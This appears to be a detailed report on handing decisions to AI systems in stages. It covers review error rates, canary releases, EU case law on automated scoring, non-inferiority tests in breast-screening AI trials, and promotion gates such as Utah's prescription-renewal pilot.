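Outside robotics, averaging is often sound when the person and the AI estimate the same quantity. For example, a physician and an AI might each estimate the probability that a prescription renewal is unsafe. If their estimates are 10% and 20%, the organisation can average them to 15% and compare that with its cut-off.

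Averaging the physician's and the AI's estimates helps more when their errors are less correlated. If neither is biased, each one's errors have a standard deviation of s, and the correlation between their errors is ρ, then the errors of an equally weighted average have a standard deviation of s·√((1 + ρ)/2). When s is 10 percentage points, this is about 7 points if the errors are independent and 9.5 if ρ is 0.8. The physician should therefore record her estimate before she sees the AI's. Otherwise she may adopt its mistakes, which would remove most of the benefit.

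Averaging breaks down in other situations:

- **The choices have no useful middle.** *Synthesis of Provably Correct Autonomy Protocols for Shared Control* (2019) gives the example of a person who commands "up" and a system that commands "right", which can't be blended into one definite command. The same is true of granting and refusing a loan. If two doctors each prefer a different drug, half a dose of both may be worse than either.
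- **One party knows something decisive.** A physician who remembers that a patient reacted badly to a drug may put the risk at 95% when the AI puts it at 5%. The average of 50% hides the fact that one of them has a good reason.
- **The numbers mean different things.** If an AI is right only 70% of the time when it reports 90% confidence, someone has to correct its scores before averaging them with anyone else's.

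### One party reviewing the other

The reviewer is usually a person, as in Utah, but Penda Health's AI Consult checks the clinician's work. In either case, the reviewer's powers matter as much as the timing of the review. A loan officer who sees only the AI's refusals can approve a good applicant it turned down but can't stop a bad loan it approved. An organisation can also give the AI more influence without changing who makes the final decision, for example by requiring reviewers to write a justification whenever they overrule it.

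Reviewers make mistakes in both directions, so review doesn't always help. Suppose the AI's error rate is r, the reviewer corrects a share q of its errors, and she wrongly overturns a share f of its correct decisions. Then:

error rate after review = r(1 − q) + (1 − r)f

Suppose an AI gets 5% of decisions wrong, and a reviewer corrects 60% of those errors but wrongly changes 1% of the correct decisions. The final error rate is about 3%, so review removes two fifths of the errors. If a new version of the AI gets only 1% of decisions wrong and the reviewer performs as before, the final error rate is about 1.4%. This is higher than the AI's own 1% because the reviewer now introduces more errors than she corrects.

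This is an argument for less review of a very accurate AI only when both kinds of error are about equally harmful. For prescriptions they often aren't, since a delayed renewal usually does less harm than an unsafe one. Treating q and f as fixed is also optimistic, because reviewers' habits can change as they get used to the AI.

### Canary release

Software companies often give a new version of a program to a small share of users before everyone else, which is called a canary release. In the same way, an organisation can let an AI decide a random 5% of cases while people decide the rest, then raise the AI's share if the results are good. To undo the change, it sets the AI's share of new cases back to zero.

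A canary has an advantage over routing because it assigns cases at random, so the AI and the people get roughly the same mix of easy and hard cases. With the 10,000 cases from the earlier example, a 5% canary gives the AI 500 cases, of which about 350 are easy and 150 are hard. The AI makes about 26 errors where people would have made 19. The organisation finds out about the AI's weakness after around 7 extra errors, compared with 140 if the AI had replaced people on every case.

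Whether the team notices the higher error rate depends on how it analyses the results. An overall record of 26 errors in 500 decisions has a 95% confidence interval of about 3.6% to 7.5%, which includes the human rate of 3.8%, so the overall record looks inconclusive. About 22 of those errors would be among the 150 hard cases, where the interval is about 10% to 21%, clearly above the human rate of 8%. The team therefore needs a way to identify hard cases in advance and a way to find out which decisions were wrong.

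Canary release also works well with routing. If an organisation wants to lower its confidence cut-off, it can give the AI a random share of the cases just below the current cut-off and leave the rest to people. It can then directly compare the AI's error rate with people's on the cases it is thinking of moving to the AI.

A canary covers only a small share of decisions, so it can miss rare faults. A fault that occurs once in 10,000 decisions will probably not appear in 500. If cases affect one another, as when many orders draw on the same stock, results from giving the AI 5% of decisions may not predict what happens when it makes all of them. The organisation should usually randomise by person instead of by request, so that the same patient doesn't alternate between the AI and a physician. Because the AI's decisions take effect, the people assigned to it bear the risk of its errors. In medicine,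 this is close to a clinical trial and may call for similar consent.

### Nominal and real authority

Under any of these arrangements, the party with formal authority may not be the one who determines the outcome. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on what this means in law in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). The case concerns SCHUFA, a German company that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and supplies the score to lenders.

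A lender refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. When she asked for the data behind it, SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that lenders made the actual decisions.

Her case depended on Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data. The article gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. If SCHUFA only gave advice and a lender decided, Article 22 would not apply to the score.

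The Court disagreed, holding that calculating a score is itself an automated decision when a lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". The Court reasoned that any other reading would leave a gap in protection. SCHUFA wouldn't have to explain the score because it would not have made a decision, and the lender couldn't explain it because it generally doesn't know how SCHUFA calculated it.

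Article 22 of the GDPR prohibits decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person, unless the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by EU or national law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Even then, safeguards are required. Adding a human reviewer who nearly always follows the system's score does not avoid the prohibition.

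The Court treated the score as a decision because of a factual finding about how banks used it. A commentary on Verfassungsblog (2023), a German legal blog, points out that the same score could therefore be advice at a bank whose staff often overrule it. The Court gave no percentage at which advice becomes a decision, so an organisation can't be sure from its written procedures alone which of the two a score is.

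A case about Uber helps clarify what real authority requires. Four drivers challenged the company for deactivating their accounts after its systems flagged suspected fraud. *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026) reports that the court found no proof of meaningful human intervention for three of them. Uber had not heard the drivers, and had not shown that its reviewers had enough information and authority to change the outcome.

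To test how much authority reviewers really have, an organisation can ask them to record their own decision on a sample of cases before they see the AI's. It can then check how often the reviewer's decision stands when the two differ. This is more useful than measuring how often reviewers overrule the AI, because a 1% rate could mean either that they rarely question the AI or that it is nearly always right.

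### The law in 2026

Article 22 and the SCHUFA judgment still apply, but German law has had an exception for scoring since 20 November 2026, when Section 37a of the Federal Data Protection Act took effect. Six days later, Germany's data protection authorities set out their reading of it in the Datenschutzkonferenz's *Anwendungsbereich des neuen § 37a BDSG bei Scoring-Sachverhalten* (2026). They treat it as a national exception to the Article 22 ban, of the kind the GDPR permits. A company still needs one of the GDPR's general legal grounds to use the underlying personal data.

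SCHUFA also lost its blanket trade secret defence in October 2026, when Germany's Federal Court of Justice required it to explain how it weighs each type of data, according to Rijo (2026), in *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court*. A court in Dresden must now rehear four cases.

The European Commission has proposed changing the test for when an automated decision is "necessary" for a contract. Currently, a driver or borrower can argue that automation wasn't necessary because a person could have decided just as well. Under the proposal, part of a package called the Digital Omnibus, that argument would no longer be enough by itself. Turki reports that researchers think the change would have strengthened Uber's position.

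The change is not yet law, and its final form is uncertain. In March 2026, EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, welcomed a draft by the member states that appeared to remove the proposed redesign of Article 22 (*Assessment of the first draft*). The member states agreed their negotiating position in October (White, *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*), but talks on a final text can't start until the European Parliament has agreed its own. Parliament was still discussing the package in mid-November.

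The EU's AI Act will add duties for systems that assess creditworthiness, but these have been postponed until 2 December 2027, as NautaDutilh's *The Digital Omnibus* describes. Until then, a lender that hands decisions to an AI in stages has to rely mainly on the GDPR to judge when a score counts as a decision.

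## Testing whether the AI decides as well as people

Before an organisation gives an AI more authority, it has to show that decisions won't get worse by more than it is willing to accept. Shadow mode and prior review both let it measure how often the AI and the staff agree. This agreement rate is easy to collect because nobody has to find out which decisions were right, but for the same reason it is weak evidence of the AI's accuracy.

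### Agreement and accuracy

Suppose staff make a yes-or-no decision and are right in 90% of cases, and the AI agrees with them in 91%. The AI's own accuracy could be anything from 81% to 99%, depending on who is right in the 9% of cases where they differ. It is 81% if the staff are right in all of those cases, and 99% if the AI is.

Let H be the staff's accuracy, D the share of cases in which the two decisions differ, and x the share of all cases in which they differ and the AI is right. Then:

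AI's accuracy = H − D + 2x

Subtracting H from both sides gives the AI's lead over the staff, 2x − D, which depends only on the cases where they disagree. To find out which is more accurate, an organisation therefore needs the right answers only for those cases, because errors they share count equally against both. It still needs to know about the shared errors to work out how many people the decisions harm.

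Someone has to settle the disagreements, and an expert's verdict may be wrong too. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026) studied 45,602 women from two London screening centres, where two people normally read each mammogram. The researchers replaced the second reader with Google's AI and had 22 readers, working in pairs, arbitrate the cases that needed it. They had 39 months of follow-up, so they knew which women turned out to have cancer.

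The arbitrating pairs overruled the AI on 93 women with cancer whom it had correctly flagged. In 80 of them, the cancer was found only after that screening round. Using the pairs' verdicts as the correct answers would have counted all 93 as the AI's mistakes. The AI doesn't deserve full credit for them, though, because it failed to mark the right place in 36 of the 84 cases where experts had recorded the tumour's position.

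An agreement rate means more next to the rate at which people agree with each other. At one of the two centres, the human readers disagreed about 3.9% of women, while the first reader and the AI disagreed about 9.4%. By that measure, the AI looks like a poor substitute for a colleague. But after arbitration, the pathway with the AI found 50.1% of the cancers, compared with 48.1% for the human pathway, and its specificity was 97.0% compared with 96.4%. (Both sensitivities are low because they count cancers that nobody found until the next round, three years later.)

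The human readers may also have agreed partly because one could see the other's answer. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) ran the same AI on archived mammograms from five UK screening services. At four of them, the second reader knew what the first had decided.

Readers can also agree often by chance when one answer is rare. If two readers each picked 5% of women at random to call back, they would agree in 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5% of cases. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement above chance by the maximum possible agreement above chance. If two readers with these call-back rates agreed in 91% of cases, their kappa would be (0.91 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about 0.05, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

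### Equal totals, different errors

An AI can match people's overall accuracy and still do more harm. In an invented example, physicians and an AI each make 20 errors in 1,000 prescription renewals. The physicians renew 4 unsafe prescriptions and hold up 16 safe ones, while the AI renews 12 unsafe ones and holds up 8 safe ones. Three times as many patients therefore receive drugs they shouldn't take when the AI decides. An organisation can guard against this by testing sensitivity (the share of unsafe prescriptions caught) and specificity (the share of safe ones renewed) separately, with a limit on how far each may fall below the physicians' results.

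An overall error rate can also hide poor results for a small group. An AI with an error rate of 1.5% for nine tenths of patients and 6.5% for the rest has an overall rate of 2%. Checking each group separately would reveal the difference, but only if the smaller group has enough patients.

Kelly and colleagues studied 115,973 women, but some subgroups had too few cancers to show whether the AI met their standard. To pass, the 95% interval had to rule out the AI's sensitivity being more than 5 percentage points below the first human reader's. Among women of mixed ethnicity, the AI's sensitivity was 4.8 points lower, a difference of one cancer out of 21. It failed because the interval ran from 16 points lower to no difference. Among women from the most deprived areas, its sensitivity was 7 points higher, but it also failed because the interval ran from 10 points lower to 24 points higher.

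Neither result is good evidence that the AI is worse for these women. Kelly and colleagues estimate that a proper test needs 150 to 200 screen-detected cancers in each subgroup, which takes roughly 10,000 to 15,000 mammograms. Most single hospitals would need years to collect that many for a minority group, and until then they can't claim to have checked whether the AI is worse for that group.

### The non-inferiority test

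Finding no statistically significant difference between the AI and people doesn't show that they perform equally well, though it is often read that way. Suppose people make 4 errors in 200 cases and the AI makes 6 in another 200. The AI's error rate is 1 percentage point higher, with a 95% interval from about 2 points lower to 4 points higher. The difference isn't significant, but the data are compatible with an AI that makes three times as many errors as people. A smaller trial would be even more likely to find no significant difference.

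A non-inferiority test requires the AI's supporters to show that any loss of performance is small. Before seeing the results, the organisation fixes a non-inferiority margin, δ, which is the largest increase in error rate it will still count as "no worse". It then estimates the AI's excess error, meaning the AI's error rate minus the human one, and calculates a confidence interval. The AI passes only if the upper end of the interval is below δ. With too few cases, the interval is too wide for the AI to pass.

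These invented results use a margin of 0.5 percentage points:

| 95% interval for the AI's excess error, in points | Significant difference? | Non-inferior? |
|---|---|---|
| −0.4 to 0.3 | No | Yes |
| 0.1 to 0.4 | Yes, the AI is worse | Yes |
| −1.2 to 1.6 | No | Not shown |
| 0.6 to 1.4 | Yes, the AI is worse | No |

As the second row shows, an AI can be measurably worse than the staff and still pass, because the organisation decided in advance that it could accept a loss within a set margin. Passing is therefore meaningful only if that margin was sensible.

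Kelly and colleagues used a 5-point margin to compare the AI with the first human reader on the same mammograms. The AI passed on both sensitivity and specificity, although only its sensitivity was higher (54.1% against 43.7%). The margin allowed its specificity to be lower (94.3% against 95.2%).

The small fall in specificity means the AI would have recalled roughly 1,000 more women without cancer for further tests. Under the margin, the AI could have passed with a specificity just above 90.2%, which would have doubled the share of women without cancer who were recalled, from 4.8% to nearly 9.8%. Kelly and colleagues describe the margin as strict by the standards of earlier screening research, though they acknowledge that specificity can mask differences that matter to patients.

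A margin in percentage points can allow a large relative increase in a rare error. Before agreeing to a margin, it helps to work out how many people the extra errors would affect and to ask what the organisation gains by accepting them.

### How many cases a test needs

Small margins need large tests. If people and the AI decide separate random groups of cases and both have an error rate p, the number needed in each group is about:

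n = 2p(1 − p)(1.96 + 1.28)² / δ²

The 1.96 corresponds to a one-sided significance level of 2.5%, so an AI whose true loss equals the margin has a 2.5% chance of passing. The 1.28 corresponds to 90% power, so an AI exactly as good as the staff has a 90% chance of passing. At a 2% error rate and a margin of 0.5 points, the formula gives about 16,500 cases per group. Halving the margin to 0.25 points quadruples this to about 66,000.

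With 250 cases in each group, the number of patients in the first phase of Utah's prescription scheme, the smallest margin a test can use at the same power is about 4 percentage points. An AI could have an error rate of nearly 6%, three times the human rate, and still be within that margin.

Shadow mode makes the comparison much cheaper, because the AI and the staff decide the same cases. Random differences between two groups of patients no longer matter, and the required number depends mainly on D, the share of cases in which the decisions differ:

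n = D(1.96 + 1.28)² / δ²

If the AI and the people differ in 2% of cases, about 8,400 cases are enough, compared with 33,000 in two separate groups. The organisation also needs the right answer only for the 170 or so cases where they disagree. This assumes the right answer can be found, which isn't true of refused loan applications.

When a failure is so serious that the organisation hopes to see none, a clean record is more reassuring the more cases it covers. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives an upper 95% bound on the failure rate of about 3/n, which is known as the "rule of three".

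A test of 250 cases without a dangerous error is compatible with an error rate of up to 1.2%. To show that the rate is below one in 10,000, the organisation would need 30,000 cases without a failure. One failure in n cases raises the upper bound to about 4.7/n. These figures assume that somebody would have noticed each failure and that future cases will resemble the tested ones.

### When margins add up

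In a staged handover, the organisation may run a test like this several times. It might compare AI advice with unaided staff, then prior review with AI advice, then retrospective review with prior review, then a sampled audit with retrospective review. If each comparison uses a margin of 0.5 percentage points, all four can pass while the error rate doubles from 2% to 4%. Statisticians who test drugs call the same problem "biocreep", because each new drug may be slightly worse than the one it had to match.

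The full doubling is unlikely if the tests are sound, since a stage that is really 0.5 points worse has only a small chance of passing. But with 66,000 cases in each group, a stage that is 0.25 points worse than the last would pass nearly nine times in ten. Four such steps would bring the error rate to 3%, which is 50% higher than when people decided alone.

The remedy is to compare every stage with the original human baseline and apply one margin to the whole process. An organisation that will accept a total loss of 0.5 points must then stop once the evidence can no longer rule out a rate above 2.5%, however small the last step was.

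A baseline can become outdated, however. Kelly and colleagues chose the AI's cut-off scores using mammograms from around 2016 and ran it silently at two services in 2023 and 2024. By then, the screening machines had changed and the human readers were recalling fewer healthy women. An organisation can keep its baseline current by having staff decide a small random sample of cases without seeing the AI's output, even after the AI has taken over the rest. This takes some staff time indefinitely, but it also maintains the skill the organisation would need for a rollback.

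### The MASAI trial

Breast screening has produced some of the largest tests of this kind. Radiologists are scarce, the work is repetitive, and many of the cancers they miss are diagnosed within a few years. European programmes normally have two radiologists read each mammogram. The Swedish trial MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) tested whether an AI could identify the mammograms that need only one radiologist.

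Women attending four screening sites in south-west Sweden took part in a trial between April 2021 and December 2022. Software randomly assigned 53,043 of them to AI-supported screening and 52,872 to standard double reading, according to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, an earlier safety analysis by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, describes the procedure. The AI, Transpara, gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10.

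The radiologists could see the score. For scores of 8 and above, the AI also marked suspicious areas, which they looked at after reading the images without the marks. They had instructions to recall women in the riskiest 1% unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. Before each session, a radiologist rolled a die to decide which group's mammograms to read, so that the better readers wouldn't be concentrated in one group.

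The main measure was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. This rate takes years to measure, so the researchers ran a quicker safety check on the first 80,000 women. They could have halted the trial if screening with the AI had found only 3 cancers per 1,000 women. It found 6.1, compared with 5.1 under double reading.

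For interval cancers, the margin was 20%, so the upper end of the confidence interval for the ratio between the groups had to stay below 1.2. At the control group's rate, a 20% rise would mean about 35 extra interval cancers per 100,000 women. Lång and colleagues explain the margin by the trade-off between interval cancers and reading work. It therefore reflects a judgement, which can't be settled statistically, about how many late diagnoses the saved work is worth.

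Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the final results in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The table also includes the number of readings from the earlier safety analysis.

| | AI-supported reading | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women (95% interval) | 1.55 (1.23–1.92) | 1.76 (1.42–2.15) |
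| Invasive interval cancers | 75 | 89 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Readings, first 80,000 women | 46,345 | 83,231 |

The ratio of interval cancer rates was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The AI-supported method passed because the upper end was below 1.2. The confidence interval also includes 1, so the trial didn't show that the method reduces interval cancers, even though there were fewer of them. Radiologists did 44% less reading with the AI-supported method.

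The AI method passed only narrowly. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the control group. By the usual approximation for such ratios, 84 in the AI group would have raised the upper limit to about 1.21, and the method would have failed the non-inferiority test. Interval cancers are so rare that two more could change the result even in a trial of 105,915 women. That failure would not have shown that the AI was worse, and the best estimate would still have favoured it.

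England launched a bigger trial in November 2026, which is due to involve nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026). If a trial of that size split women evenly and found the same rates as MASAI, the interval around 0.88 would narrow to roughly 0.78 to 0.99.

MASAI's higher sensitivity may also overstate the AI's benefit. Based on the sensitivities and interval cancer counts, screening found about 338 cancers with the AI and 262 without it. The AI group therefore had about 76 more cancers found at screening, but only 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the remaining extra cancers would have been found at a later screening, and finding them sooner may have helped. Others may never have caused trouble, but they still raise the measured sensitivity. Lång and colleagues raised this concern when the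 safety analysis found 60 cancers still confined to the milk ducts or lobules in the AI group and 38 in the control group. In the final results, sensitivity was higher for invasive cancers but not for these early ones, which makes the concern less pressing.

For an organisation planning a handover, the trial's most important limit is that a radiologist read every mammogram and made every decision to recall. The AI changed how many radiologists read each image and what information they had, but it never cleared a woman by itself. The trial therefore supports replacing two readers with one reader and an AI for most women, but not removing the remaining reader.

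The study had other limits. All the reading took place at one centre, with one make of mammography machine and one version of the AI. The radiologists were mostly experienced, and only those with more than two years' experience could read alone.

The safety analysis gives some reason to go further and leave low-scoring mammograms unread. Among 30,464 women with scores of 1 to 7, radiologists found only six cancers, about one per 5,000 mammograms. If they had skipped those images, they would have avoided most of their remaining work but missed about 2% of the cancers they found.

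However, even that small loss could have put MASAI's result outside its margin. Six missed cancers in the safety analysis correspond to about eight in the full trial. If all eight had surfaced as interval cancers, the AI group would have had 90, still fewer than the control group, but the upper limit of the ratio would have been about 1.29. This is a worst case, because some would not have been found until the next screening. Even so, the trial can't replace a test in which nobody reads the low-risk images.

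### AI as the only reader

Several studies have since tested AI reading mammograms alone, mostly without letting it affect anyone's care. Kelly and colleagues' archive study is among the largest, and its AI also found a quarter of the cancers later diagnosed between screening rounds. *Large Mammography Study Affirms Value of AI in Breast Cancer Detection* (Hall, 2025) describes another retrospective comparison, of over 42,000 women, in which AI found interval and future cancers that radiologists had missed.

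Tests on archived scans tend to overstate how many cancers an AI would help find in a clinic. They count a cancer as found if the AI flags the woman, but in a clinic somebody would then have to locate it. When Kelly and colleagues checked the interval cancers that their AI had flagged, it had chosen the correct breast in 88% of cases and the exact spot in 58%. Some of the women whose cancers it didn't locate exactly might have had further tests and been told that nothing was wrong.

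The AI also did worse on live images than on archived ones. In the silent run at the two services, it at first flagged 11.3% and 12.3% of women for recall, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human readers. Fewer than 1% of the women had cancer, so almost all the extra recalls would have been false alarms. On those figures, the AI would have broken its 5-point limit on specificity at both services. After the team adjusted the cut-offs, the AI's recall rates fell to 6.7% and 10%, against 4.7% for the human readers at each service. The AI still ranked cases about as well as before, so the problem was mainly the team's original cut-offs.

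ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish trial, tested a different AI on current patients. It compared two radiologists, one radiologist with AI, and AI alone on the same 55,581 women. AI alone led to 861 recalls and the two radiologists to 1,629, according to Healthcare in Europe. Fewer recalls spare women worry and further tests, but they are an improvement only if the AI still catches the cancers.

*Economic evaluation of artificial intelligence for cancer detection* (Hill and Roadevin, 2026) used the trial's accuracy data to model the use of AI in the UK programme. In the model, reading by AI alone was the cheapest option, saving about £160 per woman over her lifetime. It had a 100% probability of being the most cost-effective option at the usual British threshold of £20,000 per year of life in full health.

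That probability is weak evidence about whether AI alone is as safe as people. The estimated health gain was 0.00009 healthy years per woman, with an interval from a loss of 0.00077 to a gain of 0.00094. At £20,000 per healthy year, even the largest loss in that range is worth only about £15, less than the saving of £160. AI alone could therefore be the most cost-effective option even if it left women slightly worse off. In the model, AI alone led to 1,535 breast cancer deaths per 100,000 women, compared with 1,545 under standard reading and 1,506 with one radiologist and AI. Removing the last radiologist therefore loses most of the reduction in deaths achieved by adding AI.

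A Spanish trial came closer to a real handover by letting the AI clear low-risk mammograms without a radiologist reading them. Radiologists read only about a third of the mammograms. Cancer detection rose by 15% and recalls by nearly 15%, according to AuntMinnie's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*. The AI had authority over the other two thirds, but only to decide that a woman needed no further tests.

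The rise in detection is encouraging, but it came entirely from the third of mammograms that people read. A large gain there could outweigh cancers missed among the rest. The number of interval cancers (those diagnosed between screenings) in the women the AI cleared would be a much better measure of how well it decided without a human reader.

*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review of research from 2015 to 2025, concludes that AI is well supported as a second reader but not as an autonomous replacement for the radiologist. Across the studies it pooled, AI reading alone had an average AUC of about 0.89, but the expected AUC in a new setting ranged from 0.73 to 0.96, so a screening programme would have to test the AI on its own patients.

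Such a programme could get its first evidence without waiting two years. Radiologists could read a random sample of the mammograms the AI had cleared, without seeing its scores, and the programme could recall any woman whose cancer the AI had missed. By the rule of three, radiologists would have to read 15,000 cleared mammograms and find no cancers to show, with 95% confidence, that the AI misses fewer than one visible cancer in every 5,000 it clears.

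## Deciding when the AI may take the next step

A test can show how well an AI decides a sample of cases, but the organisation still has to judge whether the result is good enough to give the AI more authority. If it waits for the results before deciding what is good enough, it can usually find a reason to go ahead, particularly when it has already paid for the system. A promotion gate is a set of conditions for going ahead that the organisation sets beforehand.

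### The parts of a promotion gate

For each gate between stages, the organisation has to specify what moves to the next stage, how it measures performance, what the pass mark is, how many cases it needs, who authorises the move and what sends the AI back to an earlier stage.

An AI can move to the next stage as a whole system, or one task or group of cases at a time. An AI that renews prescriptions might be reliable with blood pressure tablets but worse with blood thinners, where it has to ask about signs of bleeding. If the whole system moves up at once, many easy renewals can hide that weakness. A separate gate for each drug would expose it, but each drug would then need its own sample, and collecting enough cases for the less common ones might take years.

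The measure influences what developers try to improve. An AI can raise its agreement rate by passing every doubtful case to a person, which is often what the organisation wants. If the measure is the share of requests the AI approves, the easiest way to raise it is to approve more.

A pass mark means little without a stated number of cases, since 98% agreement could mean 49 cases out of 50 or 4,900 out of 5,000.

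The person who authorises the next step should be free to refuse even when the AI has passed, because the measure may have missed something. It helps if that person has nothing to gain from giving the AI more control. The organisation should also decide in advance when it will go back to an earlier stage. Once the reviewers have other work, returning to full review is expensive, and managers will be tempted to wait for more evidence of a problem.

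### Two proposed rules

*The Digital Apprentice* (Weber and Taneja, 2026) gives one of the more exact sets of rules. It describes an AI agent that learns a particular professional's way of working, with each skill moving separately through four stages. At first the agent only observes. It then writes drafts that a supervisor reviews in full, then proposes outputs that a person has to approve, and finally acts alone while software monitors it.

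The move from observing to drafting needs only a person's authorisation. After that, promotion depends mainly on the correction rate, which is the share of outputs in a window of N consecutive outputs that a person had to correct. A skill moves up only if:

- its correction rate is lower than it was three windows earlier
- its correction rate is no higher than a fixed limit
- enough of its outputs clear a quality threshold, where a validated automatic scorer exists
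- a person authorises the move and the system records it

The system automatically demotes a skill when its correction rate exceeds a second limit or when new inputs look too different from earlier ones. To be promoted again, the skill must meet all the conditions afresh. Making demotion easier than promotion is sensible because a needless demotion wastes some of the reviewers' time, while a premature promotion can harm people.

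The requirement for improvement works less well. A skill that needed no corrections in either window would not advance, because its correction rate can't fall below zero. A skill that isn't improving will often pass by luck. With windows of 50 outputs and a steady true correction rate of 4%, the later window has fewer corrections than the earlier one about 40% of the time. The decision therefore has to depend mostly on the fixed limit, but Weber and Taneja don't suggest a value for it or for the window size.

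The correction rate also becomes less informative once the agent acts alone. People then step in only for exceptions, so an error nobody looks at counts as an output that needed no correction. Separate checks for changes in the inputs or in output quality may catch some of these errors. Weber and Taneja acknowledge that even at the earlier stages, a low correction rate can mean the reviewer has stopped checking carefully, and they recommend planting test cases from time to time.

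The experiment didn't test the promotion rule. It used 40 to 60 prompts for each condition, and a second AI model scored the outputs. When requests moved to a new topic, the average score fell from 0.957 to 0.930, then returned to 0.957 after the system changed how it produced answers. This illustrates how monitoring could detect and correct a decline, but the experiment had no confidence intervals or significance tests. Nobody has yet shown that skills that meet the promotion rule perform well afterward.

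A 2025 proposal for deploying new versions of software ties its trust tiers to 30, 50 and 100 decisions. By the rule of three, a perfect record is compatible with an error rate of up to about 10% after 30 decisions, 6% after 50 and 3% after 100. A software team that can reverse a bad release within minutes might accept such rates, but they would be far too high for prescriptions. The tiers, like the Digital Apprentice, have had little testing.

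### Testing until the AI passes

Under Weber and Taneja's rule, a skill that fails in one window can be retested in each later window until it passes. This makes the gate easier to pass than it looks, because each retest is another chance to pass by luck.

Suppose a gate requires an agreement rate above 98% in 250 cases, which allows at most 4 disagreements. An AI with a true agreement rate of 97% should fail, since it will average 7.5 disagreements in 250 cases. But it has about a 13% chance of a lucky batch with 4 or fewer. If it gets a new batch after every failure, the chance that it has passed by attempt k is:

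1 − (1 − 0.13)ᵏ

That comes to 13% after one attempt, about 50% after five and 75% after ten, although the AI hasn't improved at all.

A similar problem arises when an organisation keeps a running record and promotes the AI the first time the record looks good enough. The effect is smaller because successive checks share most of their data, but it is still substantial. If a standard test has a 5% chance of a false positive, checking the accumulating data five times at even intervals raises that chance to about 14%, and checking ten times raises it to about 19%.

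Dividing cases into groups also raises the chance that at least one group will pass by luck. If an organisation has nine drug groups, none of them ready, and each has a 5% chance of passing by luck, there is a 37% chance that at least one will pass.

The simplest remedy is to set the number of cases in advance and judge the result once. An organisation that wants to check results earlier can apply a stricter test at each check. For example, allowing a 1% chance of a false pass at each of five checks keeps the total chance below 5%. A developer whose AI fails should be able to fix it and try again, but the new version needs new cases, and the organisation should take the number of earlier failures into account, because an AI that hasn't improved can still pass by luck if it is tested enough times.

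Frequent checks are much less of a problem for demotion than for promotion. They will sometimes lead to demoting an AI that was performing well, but that does less harm than promoting an AI that isn't ready.

### Utah's first prescribing pilot

Utah's prescription renewals show how a regulator has handled these choices. Doctronic and the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy signed a 12-month agreement in October 2025. It ends prior review after 250 patients and retrospective review of every renewal after another 1,000.

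The agreement lists benchmarks for each stage but sets no numerical pass marks. The first-stage benchmarks are the share of eligible requests the AI approves, how often the AI and physicians agree, and the share of renewals that reach the pharmacy successfully. Later stages add how often patients and pharmacists ask for a physician, then patient satisfaction and speed. Nobody can tell from the document whether, for example, matching physicians' decisions 90% of the time would be enough. The approval rate is also a strange choice for a safety gate, since an AI that renewed everything would score 100%.

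The state's general account of its pilots is stricter. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a clinical AI ordinarily has to reach a numerical agreement rate before it moves to lighter monitoring, and it can't advance if it misses the benchmark. Doctronic also needs the office's approval to move to the second stage. Without a published number, the move depends in practice on that approval. The office can refuse it for good reasons, but outsiders can't check whether it has applied a consistent standard.

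Accounts of the pilot disagree about what the 250 threshold counts because the state changed the rule. The signed agreement refers to the first 250 patients overall, while *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, by the law firm Dinsmore, describes physician review of the first 250 renewals in each drug class. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, the pilot originally moved up a stage after 250 prescriptions in total, but now each medication group moves up separately once it reaches 250.

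The sources also conflict on what follows prior review. Dinsmore and Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* both describe going straight to a check of about 10% of cases. Under the signed agreement, physicians first review every renewal for the next 1,000 patients, and the state's published list of changes to the contract doesn't include dropping that stage.

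### How much 250 cases can show

The change to 250 per group was a considerable improvement, because the original gate covered about 190 drugs. With one renewal per patient, 250 patients would provide an average of 1.3 cases per drug. Even if every drug were equally common, the chance that a particular drug never appeared would be (1 − 1/190)²⁵⁰, or about 27%. The AI would therefore have gained authority over roughly 50 drugs for which no physician had checked a single renewal. Some drugs are much more common than others, so the number would probably be higher.

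Across all the drugs, 250 clean cases are consistent with a dangerous error rate of up to 1.2%. If the next 1,000 were also clean and the AI stayed the same throughout, that upper limit would fall to 0.24%, or about one in 400.

The new rule still provides little evidence about individual drugs. The agreement sorts its drugs into nine classes. If these are the medication groups, the AI needs 2,250 renewals under prior review, an average of about 12 per drug. Twelve renewals without an error are compatible with an error rate of up to about 22% for that drug. In the class that prevents blood clots, most of the 250 renewals could be for aspirin rather than apixaban or rivaroxaban, two stronger drugs that can cause serious bleeding.

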